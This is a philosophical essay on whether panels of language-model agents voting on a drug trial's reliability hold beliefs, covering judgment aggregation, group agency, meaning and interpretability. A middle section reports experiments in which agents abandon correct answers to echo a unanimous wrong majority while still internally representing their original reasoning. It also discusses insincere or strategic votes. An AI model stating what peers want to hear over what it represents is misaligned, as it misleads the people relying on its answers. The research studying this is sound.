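Step 5 depends on the logicians' reading of "if". In ordinary English, someone can deny that the trial was randomised and also deny that it is reliable if randomised. A language-model agent might well vote no on both, so designers need to specify which reading they want. The version with "and" avoids this problem. Suppose one member accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and a third accepts only Q. Then P, Q and not-(P and Q) each get two votes. The group contradicts itself if it accepts all three, and also if it rejects all three,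 because it then accepts "P and Q" while rejecting P.

Members of a real panel may also contradict themselves, especially if the software prompts them about each claim in a separate run. List and Pettit point out that this doesn't weaken the theorem, since its conditions are harder to meet for a voting rule that must also handle inconsistent ballots.

### Ways out and what they cost

A designer has to give up at least one condition. The simplest proposal is to vote only on the premises, P and P→R, and deduce the conclusion. The panel then accepts R and can say why, although two of its three members reject R. The panel also needs a way to decide which claims are premises. A member may be more confident that the result is unreliable than about how the doctors assigned the patients, and so may prefer to reason backwards from not-R. If the majority had rejected P, the votes on the premises would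 not have settled whether R is true.

Voting on premises can also produce a conclusion that nobody holds, as in Pettigrew's case of the pencil-sharpener testers. Panels that divide work among specialists face a similar risk. Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* discusses an example in which one subgroup decides on the first premise and another on the second. The group then deduces a conclusion that every member of both subgroups rejects.

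A more general method takes the claims in a fixed order. The panel follows the majority on each claim unless its earlier verdicts already settle that claim. With the order P, P→R, R, it accepts all three, as agent A does. If it starts with R and then takes P, it rejects R, accepts P and has to reject P→R, which is agent B's ballot. If it starts with R and then takes P→R, it adopts agent C's. Two of the six possible orders lead to each ballot, so whoever sets the order effectively decides which member's ballot the panel adopts.

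Distance-based rules choose the consistent set of verdicts that differs least from the members' ballots, without ranking the claims. They count one point for every vote that a verdict contradicts. In the second trial, A's ballot differs from B's on two claims and from C's on two, so it scores 4. B's and C's ballots also score 4, and "no, yes, yes" scores 5. The designer has to break this three-way tie in some other way. Slavkovik also warns that aggregating linked judgments takes a lot of computation, though that would matter only for much larger agendas than this one.

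All of these rules let votes on one claim affect the verdict on another. A panel could instead keep the claims separate and set a different threshold for each. If it accepts P only when all three members do, but accepts P→R or R on a single vote, consistent ballots can't produce a contradiction. If everyone accepts P and somebody accepts P→R, for example, that member accepts R too, and one vote for R is enough. On the second trial, the panel would conclude that it wasn't randomised but is reliable, a combination none of the agents accepts. List notes that relaxing this part of systematicity doesn't help in general, particularly with more complex agendas.

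Letting the panel have no verdict on some claims is safer. If at most three claims are needed to produce a contradiction, the panel can stay consistent by accepting only claims that get more than two thirds of the votes. Fewer than a third of the members then reject any given accepted claim, so for any three accepted claims, at least one member accepts all three. Since that member is consistent, the three claims are too. A panel of three would need unanimity, and would have no verdict on any of the claims about the second trial. A panel of nine would need seven votes. It might accept P and P→R with seven votes each but not accept R, which follows from them, because R got only five. A hospital that has to decide whether to use the drug may have little use for a panel with no verdict, although it is sometimes accurate to say that the panel has no view.

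Contradictions also disappear if the members can be arranged in a row so that, for every claim, all the yes votes are on one side and all the no votes on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority verdicts then match the middle member's ballot. Agents A, B and C cannot be arranged this way, because each disagrees with both others on some claim, so none of them can be in the middle. Discussion might change members' opinions enough to make such an arrangement possible. Slavkovik wrote that people usually talk until they agree, a shortcut not yet available to artificial agents. Language-model agents can do this, but nothing guarantees that discussion will produce such an arrangement, or that they will agree for good reasons.

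*Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* (Porello 2017) keeps majority rule and changes the logic. Its logic has two kinds of "and". One requires a single coalition of members to support both parts, while the other allows a different coalition to support each part. This blocks some of the inferences that make majority verdicts contradictory. The approach describes majority voting well, but whoever uses the verdicts has to reason with the same unusual logic. A language model that reads "the trial was randomised" and "if it was randomised, it is reliable" will probably draw the ordinary conclusion that the trial is reliable.

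### When one agent writes the conclusion

If the agent that writes up the votes is told to report the majority on each claim, it will report a contradiction about the second trial. If it is told to write a coherent conclusion, it has to drop P, drop P→R or accept R. The votes favour none of these options, so the choice comes from the writing agent's own weights and context.

List and Pettit discuss the human version of this arrangement. A group can authorise one person to settle all its judgments, or only those where a contradiction arises, perhaps with a right of appeal. This gives up anonymity, and it produces consistent judgments only if that person's own judgments are consistent. List reports a later theorem showing that if we drop anonymity and keep the other conditions, the only rules left are dictatorships.

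Moen holds that a group under a dictator is not an agent, because its attitudes are just the dictator's. By the same reasoning, if the writing agent would have reached a conclusion however the panel voted, the conclusion is that agent's own, and it is misleading to call it the panel's belief. If the writing agent follows the votes and intervenes only when they conflict, it is more accurate to call the conclusion the panel's verdict, with one agent breaking deadlocks. Engineers can tell which case they have by varying the votes and the writing agent separately and seeing how the conclusion changes.

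### Repairing contradictions

Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that a group's response to the dilemma can make it an agent. He claims that any group that avows purposes will face the dilemma and is bound to resolve it by holding the group as a whole to the demands of reason. He thinks groups that do this have intentions of their own and are even persons of a kind.

Inconsistencies often build up over a series of votes. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to increase defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. A majority might well say no, and the party then has to revise at least one of these decisions if it wants a programme it could carry out.

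To do this, a panel needs a memory of its verdicts that later runs use, so the hospital's database would count only if the panel consulted it. It also needs a way to check those verdicts for contradictions. A program can test whether formulas such as P, P→R and not-R can all be true together, but someone or something must first translate the English verdicts into formulas. A language-model agent could compare the sentences directly, though it might miss a contradiction or find one that isn't there. Once the system has found a contradiction, it needs a way to choose which verdict to give up and to correct anything that relied on that verdict, such as advice already drafted.

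One possible method is a straw vote, which Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, takes from List and Pettit's later work. The members list the changes that would restore consistency and vote on them. For the second trial, A would want the panel to accept R, B would want it to drop P→R, and C would want it to drop P. Each option would get one vote, so the straw vote wouldn't decide between them.

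The panel could instead ask its members to re-examine the evidence. Suppose the trial's records show that a computer assigned the treatments at random. Agent C should then accept P and, if it still accepts P→R, accept R too. A majority would then accept all three claims. This looks much more like reasoning than a tie-break does, because the correction depends on facts about the trial.

Pettit's proposal may seem circular, since it seems that only an agent can find a contradiction and care about it. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by building the checking step in advance. I don't think this necessarily makes the engineers the ones who repair the contradictions, because evolution and upbringing shaped people's habit of dropping contradictions, and it is still their habit.

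### The argument for irreducible group beliefs

List and Pettit went on to argue that some groups have attitudes that we cannot reduce to their members' attitudes. Applied to the beliefs of a panel, the argument is roughly:

1. If a group is an agent, its beliefs about linked claims must be reasonably consistent.
2. No rule that treats members alike and decides every claim in the same way, from the votes on that claim alone, can guarantee this.
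3. So a group agent's belief about a claim doesn't always follow from what its members think about that claim.
4. So we need to ascribe beliefs to the group itself in order to explain what it does.

The third step is well supported. If the panel votes on premises, it accepts R, and the votes on R don't explain why. But the votes on P and P→R do, and anyone with the table can work out the verdict. List and Pettit accept that a group's agency depends entirely on its members. They argue for the fourth step by comparing members to neurons. Patterns in a person's behaviour are hard to find by looking at neurons, they say, and patterns in a group's behaviour may be just as hard to find by looking at its members.

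Flanagan objects that the argument assumes, without saying so, that we could identify a group's attitude even if no rule derived it from the members' attitudes. We can learn what a person thinks by asking, without knowing anything about neurons, but a group can answer only through a spokesperson, who needs a rule, such as majority rule, to know the group's view. So the group attitudes we can identify all follow from rules. Since no acceptable rule guarantees that a group's intentions will fit its beliefs, he concludes that group attitudes are not always fully rational. Courts seem to support his conclusion. We accept a court's decision because most judges voted for it, even when a tally of the judges' published reasons yields majority beliefs that conflict with it.

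His account fits an ordinary panel well, since the panel's verdict is whatever its voting rule produces. But a defender of irreducible beliefs could question the claim about identification. Flanagan thinks behaviour other than testimony can reveal something like anger but not a decision to ban a drug, which is more plausible for courts than for software. Engineers can run a panel thousands of times on altered evidence and record how the rest of the system uses each verdict. Those records might reveal a belief without reference to the voting rule.

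A different reply uses the straw vote. Flanagan allows that such a rule could make a group's attitudes rational, because it includes reflection on the particular contradiction. He only denies that we normally go by such rules when we say what a group thinks. Engineers could make a straw-vote rule the official rule of their panel. The panel might then be both rational and governed by a rule, in which case his conclusion about irrationality would not apply to it. But it would not support irreducibility either, because its members' votes, including those in the straw vote, would still determine its verdicts.

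Moen's objection in *Groups as fictional agents* (2023) starts from a principle he shares with List and Pettit, that we should ascribe no more mentality to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. He argues that individuals control what a group concludes by setting the agenda and by voting against their real opinions to get the result they want. If B put only R on the agenda, the panel would reject it. If the panel votes on premises and B cares mainly about R, B can vote no on P, and the panel will no longer deduce that the trial is reliable. Moen concludes that we can explain the outcome by what individuals believe and want, and that the group agent is at best a useful fiction.

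Such voting takes some coordination. If C also voted strategically, against P→R, and both agents kept their ballots consistent, B and C would swap ballots and the panel would still accept R.

In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen adds that strategic voting can make a group reject something all its members believe. Suppose all three members of a party believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming, but two of them oppose cutting emissions. The party votes on premises, so these two vote against the premise that the gases cause warming in order to block the cuts. The party then rejects an obvious truth, and we can understand why only by looking at its members. According to Moen, List and Pettit propose organising groups so that honest voting serves the members' interests, or persuading members to care more about the premises. Moen replies that we know of no reliable way to do this with real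 people.

Much of this depends on members being strategic, which neurons are not. The agents on the hospital's panel work in separate contexts and needn't know the aggregation rule or even that a vote is taking place, so engineers can remove many opportunities for strategic voting that a political party can't. Some risk remains because an agent told to look for grounds to reject the result might vote no on P if it also knew the rule. Agenda-setting also remains possible, since a designer who chooses the order of the claims can choose the verdict on the second trial. The designer's aims may then explain more than any belief of the panel's.

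Moen's use of agenda-setting also has a weakness. He says we can understand the outcome as the agenda-setter's work whichever way it goes. But we learn little from an explanation that fits every outcome unless we have separate evidence of what the agenda-setter wanted.

Even without strategic members, the principle of parsimony counts against group belief in a simple panel, because the votes and the rule explain everything the panel does. The case for group belief is stronger when a panel stores its verdicts and repairs them. Suppose such a panel accepted P and P→R last year, and the engineers have since replaced all three members. If it accepts R today because of those stored verdicts, we cannot explain this by the current members' opinions. Moen could reply that earlier members cast the votes that produced the stored verdicts, and someone else could say that the database explains the result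 without reference to belief. Both replies are reasonable, but neither rules out describing the stored verdicts as beliefs if they respond to evidence and guide action in the right way.

### Consistency and content

Consistency bears mainly on whether the panel has the attitude of belief. If it stores P, P→R and not-R and never responds to the contradiction, it isn't treating the three verdicts as true together. Porello says that we cannot regard a group with inconsistent majority attitudes as an agent. That seems too strict, since people often have contradictory beliefs without noticing. It is more reasonable to require that the group tend to correct contradictions when they are found.

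Consistency does much less to determine what the verdicts are about. Suppose "reliable" meant "well written up" in all of the panel's verdicts. Every ballot in the table would still be consistent, the majority verdicts would still contradict one another, and every repair would still work. A panel whose members responded only to how tidy a report was could therefore pass any purely logical test. Consistency matters more on theories that make a sentence's links to other sentences part of its content, but those links would have to include more than logical form.

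We can't find a contradiction without assuming something about content. If "reliable" had its usual meaning in P→R but meant "well written up" in R, the three majority verdicts could all be true. Likewise, if A votes yes on "reliable" and C votes no, they may be applying different standards and not really disagreeing. Anyone who writes a checking program that uses the letter R for all of these is assuming that the word has the same content every time.

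## Whether a single agent's vote expresses a belief with content

Anyone who checks a panel's verdicts for contradictions assumes that its members' votes have content. If the votes have no content, the verdicts can't get any from them. The summative account of group belief has a stronger requirement, that most members believe the claim.

Suppose a member of the painkiller panel receives the trial report and the claim "The trial's result is reliable", and outputs "yes". The claim has a public meaning that any reader of English can grasp, and the vote seems to affirm it. The member may also have a pattern in its activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) that represents the trial's reliability, and it may believe the claim. Some of these could be true without the others. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, imagine a person who knows no French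 but pronounces French sentences from their sounds. She has plenty of beliefs, but whether the sentences mean anything when she says them is a separate question. A model can also represent a claim without believing it, as it presumably does when a user asks it to refute one.

### What the words mean

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model's text has at most derivative meaning, which it owes to the people who wrote the model's sources. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does the same word in a printed copy, because a causal chain connects it to what the biographer wrote. The copied word still refers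 to him even if a loose page flies into a broken photocopier and nobody intends to copy it.

Models often produce sentences that nobody has written before, so they don't only copy. Lederman and Mahowald defend bibliotechnism by considering two simpler programs. The first picks single words at random from its source texts. If it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word has derivative meaning, but they judge that the whole string has none, because the words came together by chance. The second takes a sentence and replaces the names in it with random ones. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but plainly meaningful, since the program reliably keeps the structure of the original. Language models preserve more than grammar, because they turn intelligible text into intelligible text, and if engineers trained them on gibberish they would almost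 certainly produce gibberish. So a new sentence can derive its meaning from the source texts through both its words and the way they are combined.

New names are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. The model described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the model couldn't have taken the reference from an earlier writer. In a second task, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald consider what would follow if models can do this, but they didn't measure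 how reliably models do it.

A defender of bibliotechnism then needs some other human source for the reference, and there are four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training. Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such training could do the task well enough.
- The model's creators. If one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the second model's text had meaning.
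- The user. A randomly generated prompt could by chance ask for the same story, and "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- The reader. They think this is the most promising reply, but it has to explain why marks that the wind makes in sand mean nothing even when we can read them.

None of these writers discusses panels, but the appeal to creators seems to work better for votes than for invented names. The hospital's staff wrote the claim, and a designer decided that the software would store a "yes" as "trial 17: reliable". *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a similar view of model text in general. A thermostat has no intentions, but its display can truly state that the temperature is 70.3 degrees because its designers built it to state such truths. A vote could get its public meaning in the same way. This explanation would be less convincing if members also proposed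 claims. Suppose one agent notices that nobody who enrolled on a Tuesday finished the trial and calls this "the Tuesday gap". The others would then vote on whether the Tuesday gap undermines the result, even though no designer decided what that phrase refers to.

Some philosophers deny that model text has literal meaning. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that literal meaning requires intentions that models can't plausibly have, and that deferring to human speakers can't replace those intentions. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that chatbots' outputs are meaningful only within a make-believe. Even if they are right, the hospital can still get a meaningful verdict, because its staff can read the output and adopt "the trial is reliable" as their own statement. The content would then come from the staff, and the votes would only have prompted the statement.

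### From representation to belief

We can learn little from public meaning about what goes on inside a member. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how researchers look for an internal representation. The researchers train a small program, called a probe, to predict some feature from the model's activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about that feature. The researchers then alter the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes to match, which would show that the model uses the information.

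Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a model that received lists of moves in the board game Othello but no rules and no picture of the board. Probes of its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited the activations for a square, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. Goldstein and Levinstein think this and similar results are strong evidence that language models represent the world, and argue that the results satisfy conditions from several leading theories of representation.

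Engineers could test a panel member in the same way. They would train a probe on its activations for trials that later proved sound or flawed, edit whatever the probe found, and see whether the vote flipped. A flip would show that the member represents something that affects its vote. But if the sound trials also had tidy reports, the flip wouldn't show whether the member represents soundness or tidiness.

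Representationalists say that a representation must also guide behaviour to count as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the model might need to mark claims internally as true or false and use the mark in deciding what to write. Some studies report that models distinguish true from false claims internally, but others dispute those studies' methods. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Herrmann and Levinstein defend a representationalist account of belief for language models in their 2024 paper on standards for belief representations, but find the evidence that the models have beliefs inconclusive.

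Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if ascribing them best explains its behaviour, whatever its internal states. Lederman and Mahowald use this idea to turn the problem of new names into an argument for beliefs. The simplest explanation of the Marion Starlight story is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre, and this also predicts how it will answer further questions about her. So anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true has some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they think the theory is. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism ascribes mental states to AI systems too readily.

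A one-word vote gives an interpreter very little to explain. An agent that breaks a programming task into steps, runs tests and changes its plan when they fail gives much more, and Goldstein and Levinstein think it natural to say that such an agent has beliefs about the code. They also mention some complications: the user sets the agent's goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour may come from a mix of training and instructions rather than a coherent set of desires.

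They think the most serious problem is instability, because slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. One reply is that each session produces a different agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. Both replies create problems for a panel. If the first is right, a member's beliefs last only as long as its session. If the second is right, the votes may be insincere, so counting them may not show what the members believe.

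A related worry is that a believer must be able to give up a belief when there is strong evidence against it, but a model's weights don't change while people use it. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do respond to evidence in their context. The activations might then be beliefs even if the information stored in the weights isn't. A member that read a retraction notice and switched its vote to "no" would pass this test. But the next run would start from the same weights, and the retraction wouldn't affect its vote unless the software supplied the notice again.

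Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, recommends more caution about the word "belief" for some systems than for others. He finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of a bare model, which only turns text into probabilities, because belief is tied to behaviour. We can speak loosely of what a chatbot thinks, but a simple chatbot can't check whether the pot over there is full of water. Less caution is needed as systems take in images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot. Shanahan is making a point about how to use words, not about what belief really is. By his standard, an agent that only receives a pasted report is a poor candidate for belief, and an agent that can look up the trial's registration, discover that the researchers changed the main outcome afterwards and revise its vote is a better one.

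### Which thing would be the believer

If a member has a belief, we still need to know what "the member" is. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates. The table applies each one to a painkiller panel whose three members run on the same weights, and gives the number of believers that would result, assuming there are any.

| Candidate | What it is | Believers in the panel |
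|---|---|---|
| Model | the weights and architecture, wherever they run | one |
| Physical instance | a piece of hardware running the model for a time | depends on how the provider distributes the work |
| Virtual instance | the model running on one conversation | three |
| Thread | one conversation, even if the software switches models partway | three |
| Instance-persona | a stretch of one conversation in which the model keeps to one character | at least three |
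| Model-persona | all the stretches, in any conversation, in which the same model has the same character | possibly one |

The number of believers matters for the summative account. If the weights are the believer, the votes yes, yes and no come from a single believer that has contradicted itself, so there is no majority of believers.

There are good reasons not to identify the agent with the model's weights. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities bound to conversation threads. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the model as a candidate because it is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. Hardware is no better a candidate, because a provider may process one step of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip handles several conversations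 at once. Chalmers calls the virtual entities' attitudes "quasi-beliefs", which lets him discuss interpreting their behaviour without deciding whether they really believe anything.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything in a conversation persists long enough to be a believer, since only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores the results of earlier processing and draws on them for every new token. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such connections, each carrying 128 numbers. Their reply requires only that earlier processing directly influences later processing. This holds even if, as a critic could object, the numbers contain no extra information because software can recompute them all from the transcript and the weights. Switching to a different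 model would break these connections, so Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that both persona views require the characters a model can adopt to be distinct and stable enough. An instruction such as "check the statistics" probably doesn't give a panel member a character of its own. If all three members remain the same helpful assistant, the panel contains only one believer on the model-persona view too.

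The other positions fit some candidates better than others. Goldstein and Levinstein's first reply to instability and the suggestion that activations are beliefs both point to the running instance. The intention behind "Marion Starlight" also seems to belong to one conversation, since the same weights would presumably use the name differently in another. Shanahan would more readily ascribe beliefs to the whole system built around a model than to the model alone.

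### Agents that give in to the majority

When a member changes its vote after seeing the others', it may have changed its mind or only its answer. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, studied this with questions that have an unstated middle step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. They call Spain the "bridge". The experiment went as follows:

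1. An agent completed the statement alone. Ni and Zou used only facts that the model knew, between 3% and 9% of a set of 45,595, and kept only those it answered correctly at this stage.
2. Three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. It was the right answer to a different question with a different bridge.
3. The agent completed the statement again, with its first answer still in view. It "gave in" if it now stated the others' answer.
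4. At the point where the second answer began, Ni and Zou looked for the original bridge in the activations.

For the last step they used a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates what words a model is ready to produce. It computes a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W · norm(J h)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, J is the average effect that changes at this layer have on the last layer, norm is a rescaling step, and W converts the result into token scores. A reading counted as a hit if the bridge ranked in the top 100 of at least 128,256 tokens. The measure is the hit rate for the bridge minus the hit rate for an unrelated control, averaged over layers that Ni and Zou chose in advance. A value of 0 means the bridge was no easier to find than the control.

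This table gives readings for agents that gave in. For the last two columns, Ni and Zou replaced the agent's first answer with "(answer submitted)".

| Model | Gave in | Bridge reading | Gave in, answer hidden | Bridge reading, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

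In three of the models, agents that gave in still represented their original bridge. Llama's agents barely did until Ni and Zou hid their first answers. The Sagrada Familia question is only an illustration of the method, because just 14 agents gave in on questions about capitals when their first answer was visible, all of them running on Qwen3.6-27B. The rest gave in on other questions, such as which country a person was born in, where the bridge is the city of birth. The result with hidden answers also shows that an agent can compute the bridge from the question alone, without working backwards from its earlier answer. An older method, which leaves out J, found little in the same layers, with readings of at most 0.06 when the first answer was visible.

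Agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind the *others'* answer, at 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the first three models. The effect came from questions where an answer fits many bridges, so it may reflect only an association between words and doesn't show that the agents reasoned back from the answer to the bridge.

Ni and Zou then tested whether the original bridge could still affect the answer, by pushing the activations towards it. At the most effective strength, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they pushed towards an unrelated bridge. Pushing towards the original bridge had no effect in Gemma or Llama. They call these results exploratory, partly because they chose the strength afterwards.

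Several parts of the project failed or told them little:

- They first tried to read the answer itself, a multiple-choice letter. As a check, a coordinator dictated which letter the agent should report, so that they knew its own answer was different. The method ranked the agent's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases, so they gave up on it.
- A planned study of bridges that are people failed its own entry rules, and they never ran it.
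- They predicted that agents with a hidden first answer would show the bridge more strongly than agents that had never answered. Only Gemma's did.
- They compared agents whose peers stated the right bridge with agents whose peers stated a wrong one. The expected difference appeared where they could test for it, but seeing the bridge in the transcript was enough to explain it.
- In free debates among three copies of each model, they counted "latent votes", meaning the candidate answer that ranked highest in each agent's activations. In the first round after the agents saw one another's answers, these were no more accurate than the stated votes in any model (for Qwen3.5-4B, 71% against 76%). Later, Qwen3.6-27B's stated answers became much worse than its latent ones, mostly because agents switched to answers that no peer had given. Ni and Zou couldn't explain this.

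The readings also depend on the cut-off. With the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100, Qwen3.5-4B's reading falls to 0.12 and the other models' readings fall to zero. A low reading doesn't show that an agent has changed its mind. When a coordinator dictated the answer, the reading fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and almost to zero in the other models, although nobody had tried to persuade the agents.

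Ni and Zou rightly call what they found "a represented premise, not a belief". In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should try to interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside. Finding the name of a city in the activations doesn't establish such an attitude, because it doesn't show that the agent represents the person in the question as having been born there, let alone that it takes this to be true.

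Still, the experiment shows that a vote count may not match what the members represent. If a panel discusses a trial and then votes three to nothing, we can't tell from the record whether all three members agreed from the start or two gave in to a confident one. Engineers can't fix this simply by counting representations, because the readings are averages over many agents, a single member might represent both premises at once (Ni and Zou didn't test this), and latent votes were generally no more accurate. The painkiller panel's members vote separately, so they don't put pressure on one another. But the third member is instructed to look for grounds to reject the result, and instructions can also make an agent state something different from what it would have answered on its own.

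### When engineers call a probability a belief

The probabilities that some engineers call beliefs are much easier to measure. Deng and colleagues write an agent's belief as

b = P(x | q, e),

where x is the answer, q is the question and e is the reasoning that the agent has already written. They then use these numbers to judge whether a group has reached full consensus. More than two thirds of the agents must agree, and their beliefs must make up more than 0.8 of the total. Suppose five of seven agents vote yes with b = 0.9 each, and two vote no with 0.5 each. The yes votes' share is 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82, so there is full consensus. If the two dissenters had 0.6 instead, the share would be about 0.79 and there would not be.

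Deng and colleagues say that the probability is a proxy and may not reflect uncertainty perfectly. It is useful for spotting unstable votes, since a vote with a probability of 0.55 could easily change if the software ran the last step again, but it is a poor measure of belief. It applies to a string of words rather than a claim, so a model that divides its probability between "yes" and "correct" will seem less sure than it is. It also depends on the reasoning so far. An agent that has just written a page of objections to the trial will probably give "no" a high probability, even if it wrote them only because it was instructed to. In Ni and Zou's experiment, agents stated the dictated answer almost every time, so its probability must have been high whatever they would have answered on their own. The probability also doesn't measure most of what makes a state a belief, such as whether the agent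 would draw conclusions from the claim or act on it later.

### What follows for the panel

Suppose the members have beliefs with content and their votes express them. Then the verdict "reliable" can inherit its content from the two yes votes, as long as both members mean the same thing by the word. If one is responding to sound methods and the other to tidy tables, the software has added up votes on two different claims. If they mean the same thing and are separate believers, the panel has an aggregate belief that the trial is reliable, though Lackey's account also requires their grounds to be compatible. This doesn't give the panel a corporate belief, because the members' beliefs don't determine what the rest of the system does with the verdict.

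Now suppose that the members represent features of the trial but believe nothing. The panel then has no belief on the summative account or on Lackey's. It might still have one on the functional account, which depends on whether the panel's own states function as beliefs. List and Pettit compare members to neurons, and nobody thinks that a neuron believes anything. The content of the panel's belief would then have to come from the members' representations, from how the verdict depends on real trials, or from how the system and the hospital use the verdict.

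If the members don't represent anything, their votes could still be useful, as a thermometer reading is. "Trial 17: reliable" would then have only its public meaning, like the sentence in the minutes of the coin-tossing doctors.

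## Theories that tie content to causes and functions

Even if a panel's members believe nothing, its verdicts might be about trials because of how they depend on trials. Tracking theories explain content by causal, informational or functional links between a state and the world. They aim to account for underived content, which doesn't come from anyone else's thoughts or agreements. The symbol "%" means percent because people agreed to use it that way, but people could presumably think about percentages before they had the symbol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that such a theory may not assume any meaning, since meaning is what it has to explain.

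It helps to compare three versions of the hospital's panel:

- The *counting panel* takes three votes, applies majority rule and reports the verdict.
- The *recording panel* also receives its own feed of documents, such as trial registrations and retraction notices. It stores its verdicts in a record that guides later steps, including which trials to re-examine and what treatment advice to draft.
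- The *tuned panel* is a counting panel whose prompts and voting rule the engineers have adjusted. They tried many settings on trials that other researchers had since attempted to repeat, so that everyone knew which were sound, and kept the settings with the most accurate verdicts.

Suppose all three share a defect, so their verdict is "reliable" both for sound trials and for unsound trials in famous journals. We would like to call the verdicts on the unsound trials false. The philosophers who devised tracking theories didn't discuss panels like these.

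### How a state can be false

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joan sees a small fox and thinks that a cat is there. If foxes sometimes cause this state, then it means "a cat or a small fox is there", and Joan is right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because every apparent mistake becomes part of the content. In the same way, "reliable" would mean "sound or in a famous journal", and the panel would never be wrong to call a famous journal's trial reliable.

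A causal theory could count only causes under normal conditions. This would exclude foxes, since in good light cats cause Joan's state and foxes don't. But it is hard to say which conditions are normal without assuming what the state means. We could call conditions normal for the panel when a journal's name doesn't sway the members, but we would choose that description only because we already took the verdict to be about soundness. And even if Joan's state means "cat" in good light, we would still need to explain why it means the same in bad light.

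### Dretske's indicators

Fred Dretske begins with the sense in which smoke means fire. A state R indicates a condition C if C obtains and

P(C | R) = 1,

given certain background conditions. Nothing can indicate what isn't so, which means that indication alone leaves no room for error. Dretske therefore held that a state represents C if it has the *function* of indicating C. Things can fail to perform their functions, as a damaged heart does, so a state can represent C when C is absent. The function comes from natural selection or learning.

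On Dretske's theory, the counting panel's verdict of "reliable" indicates that at least two members voted yes, since it guarantees that much, but it doesn't guarantee that the trial is sound. The panel also hasn't learned anything that would give the verdict the function of indicating soundness, so it passes on whatever its members track.

Even when a state has a function, it can be unclear what that function is. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone lures the bacteria upwards with a bar magnet, this causes an error if the magnets' function is to indicate that mud, but not if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Similarly, when a panel only receives reports, its verdict might be about the trial or merely about the text describing it. Dretske suggested that a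 state can be about the more distant thing if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it, though philosophers dispute whether this works. The recording panel has several ways to get information about each trial, but its engineers fixed the list. A system that learned to use new kinds of evidence would have a better claim to verdicts about the trials themselves.

The tuned panel has a learning period, and Dretske once proposed that such a period fixes content. Jerry Fodor objected that a student who has learned to recognise dogs might have responded in the same way to a fox just before the lessons ended, so the theory gives no reason to say that the student learned to recognise dogs rather than dogs or foxes. The same doubt applies to the panel if no unsound trial from a famous journal came up during tuning, because the panel might have responded to one as it did to sound trials.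 The engineers may have intended the panel to recognise soundness, but appealing to their intentions brings in content that the theory was supposed to do without.

### Fodor's dependent causes

Fodor's own theory needs no learning period. In the encyclopedia's version, a state means P if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that Ps cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, it does so only because Ps do, and Ps would still cause it if the other thing didn't.
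3. This dependence holds at each moment, and isn't merely a matter of which link came first.

Foxes cause "dog" thoughts only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing such thoughts, foxes would stop too, but we could learn not to mistake foxes for dogs and still recognise dogs.

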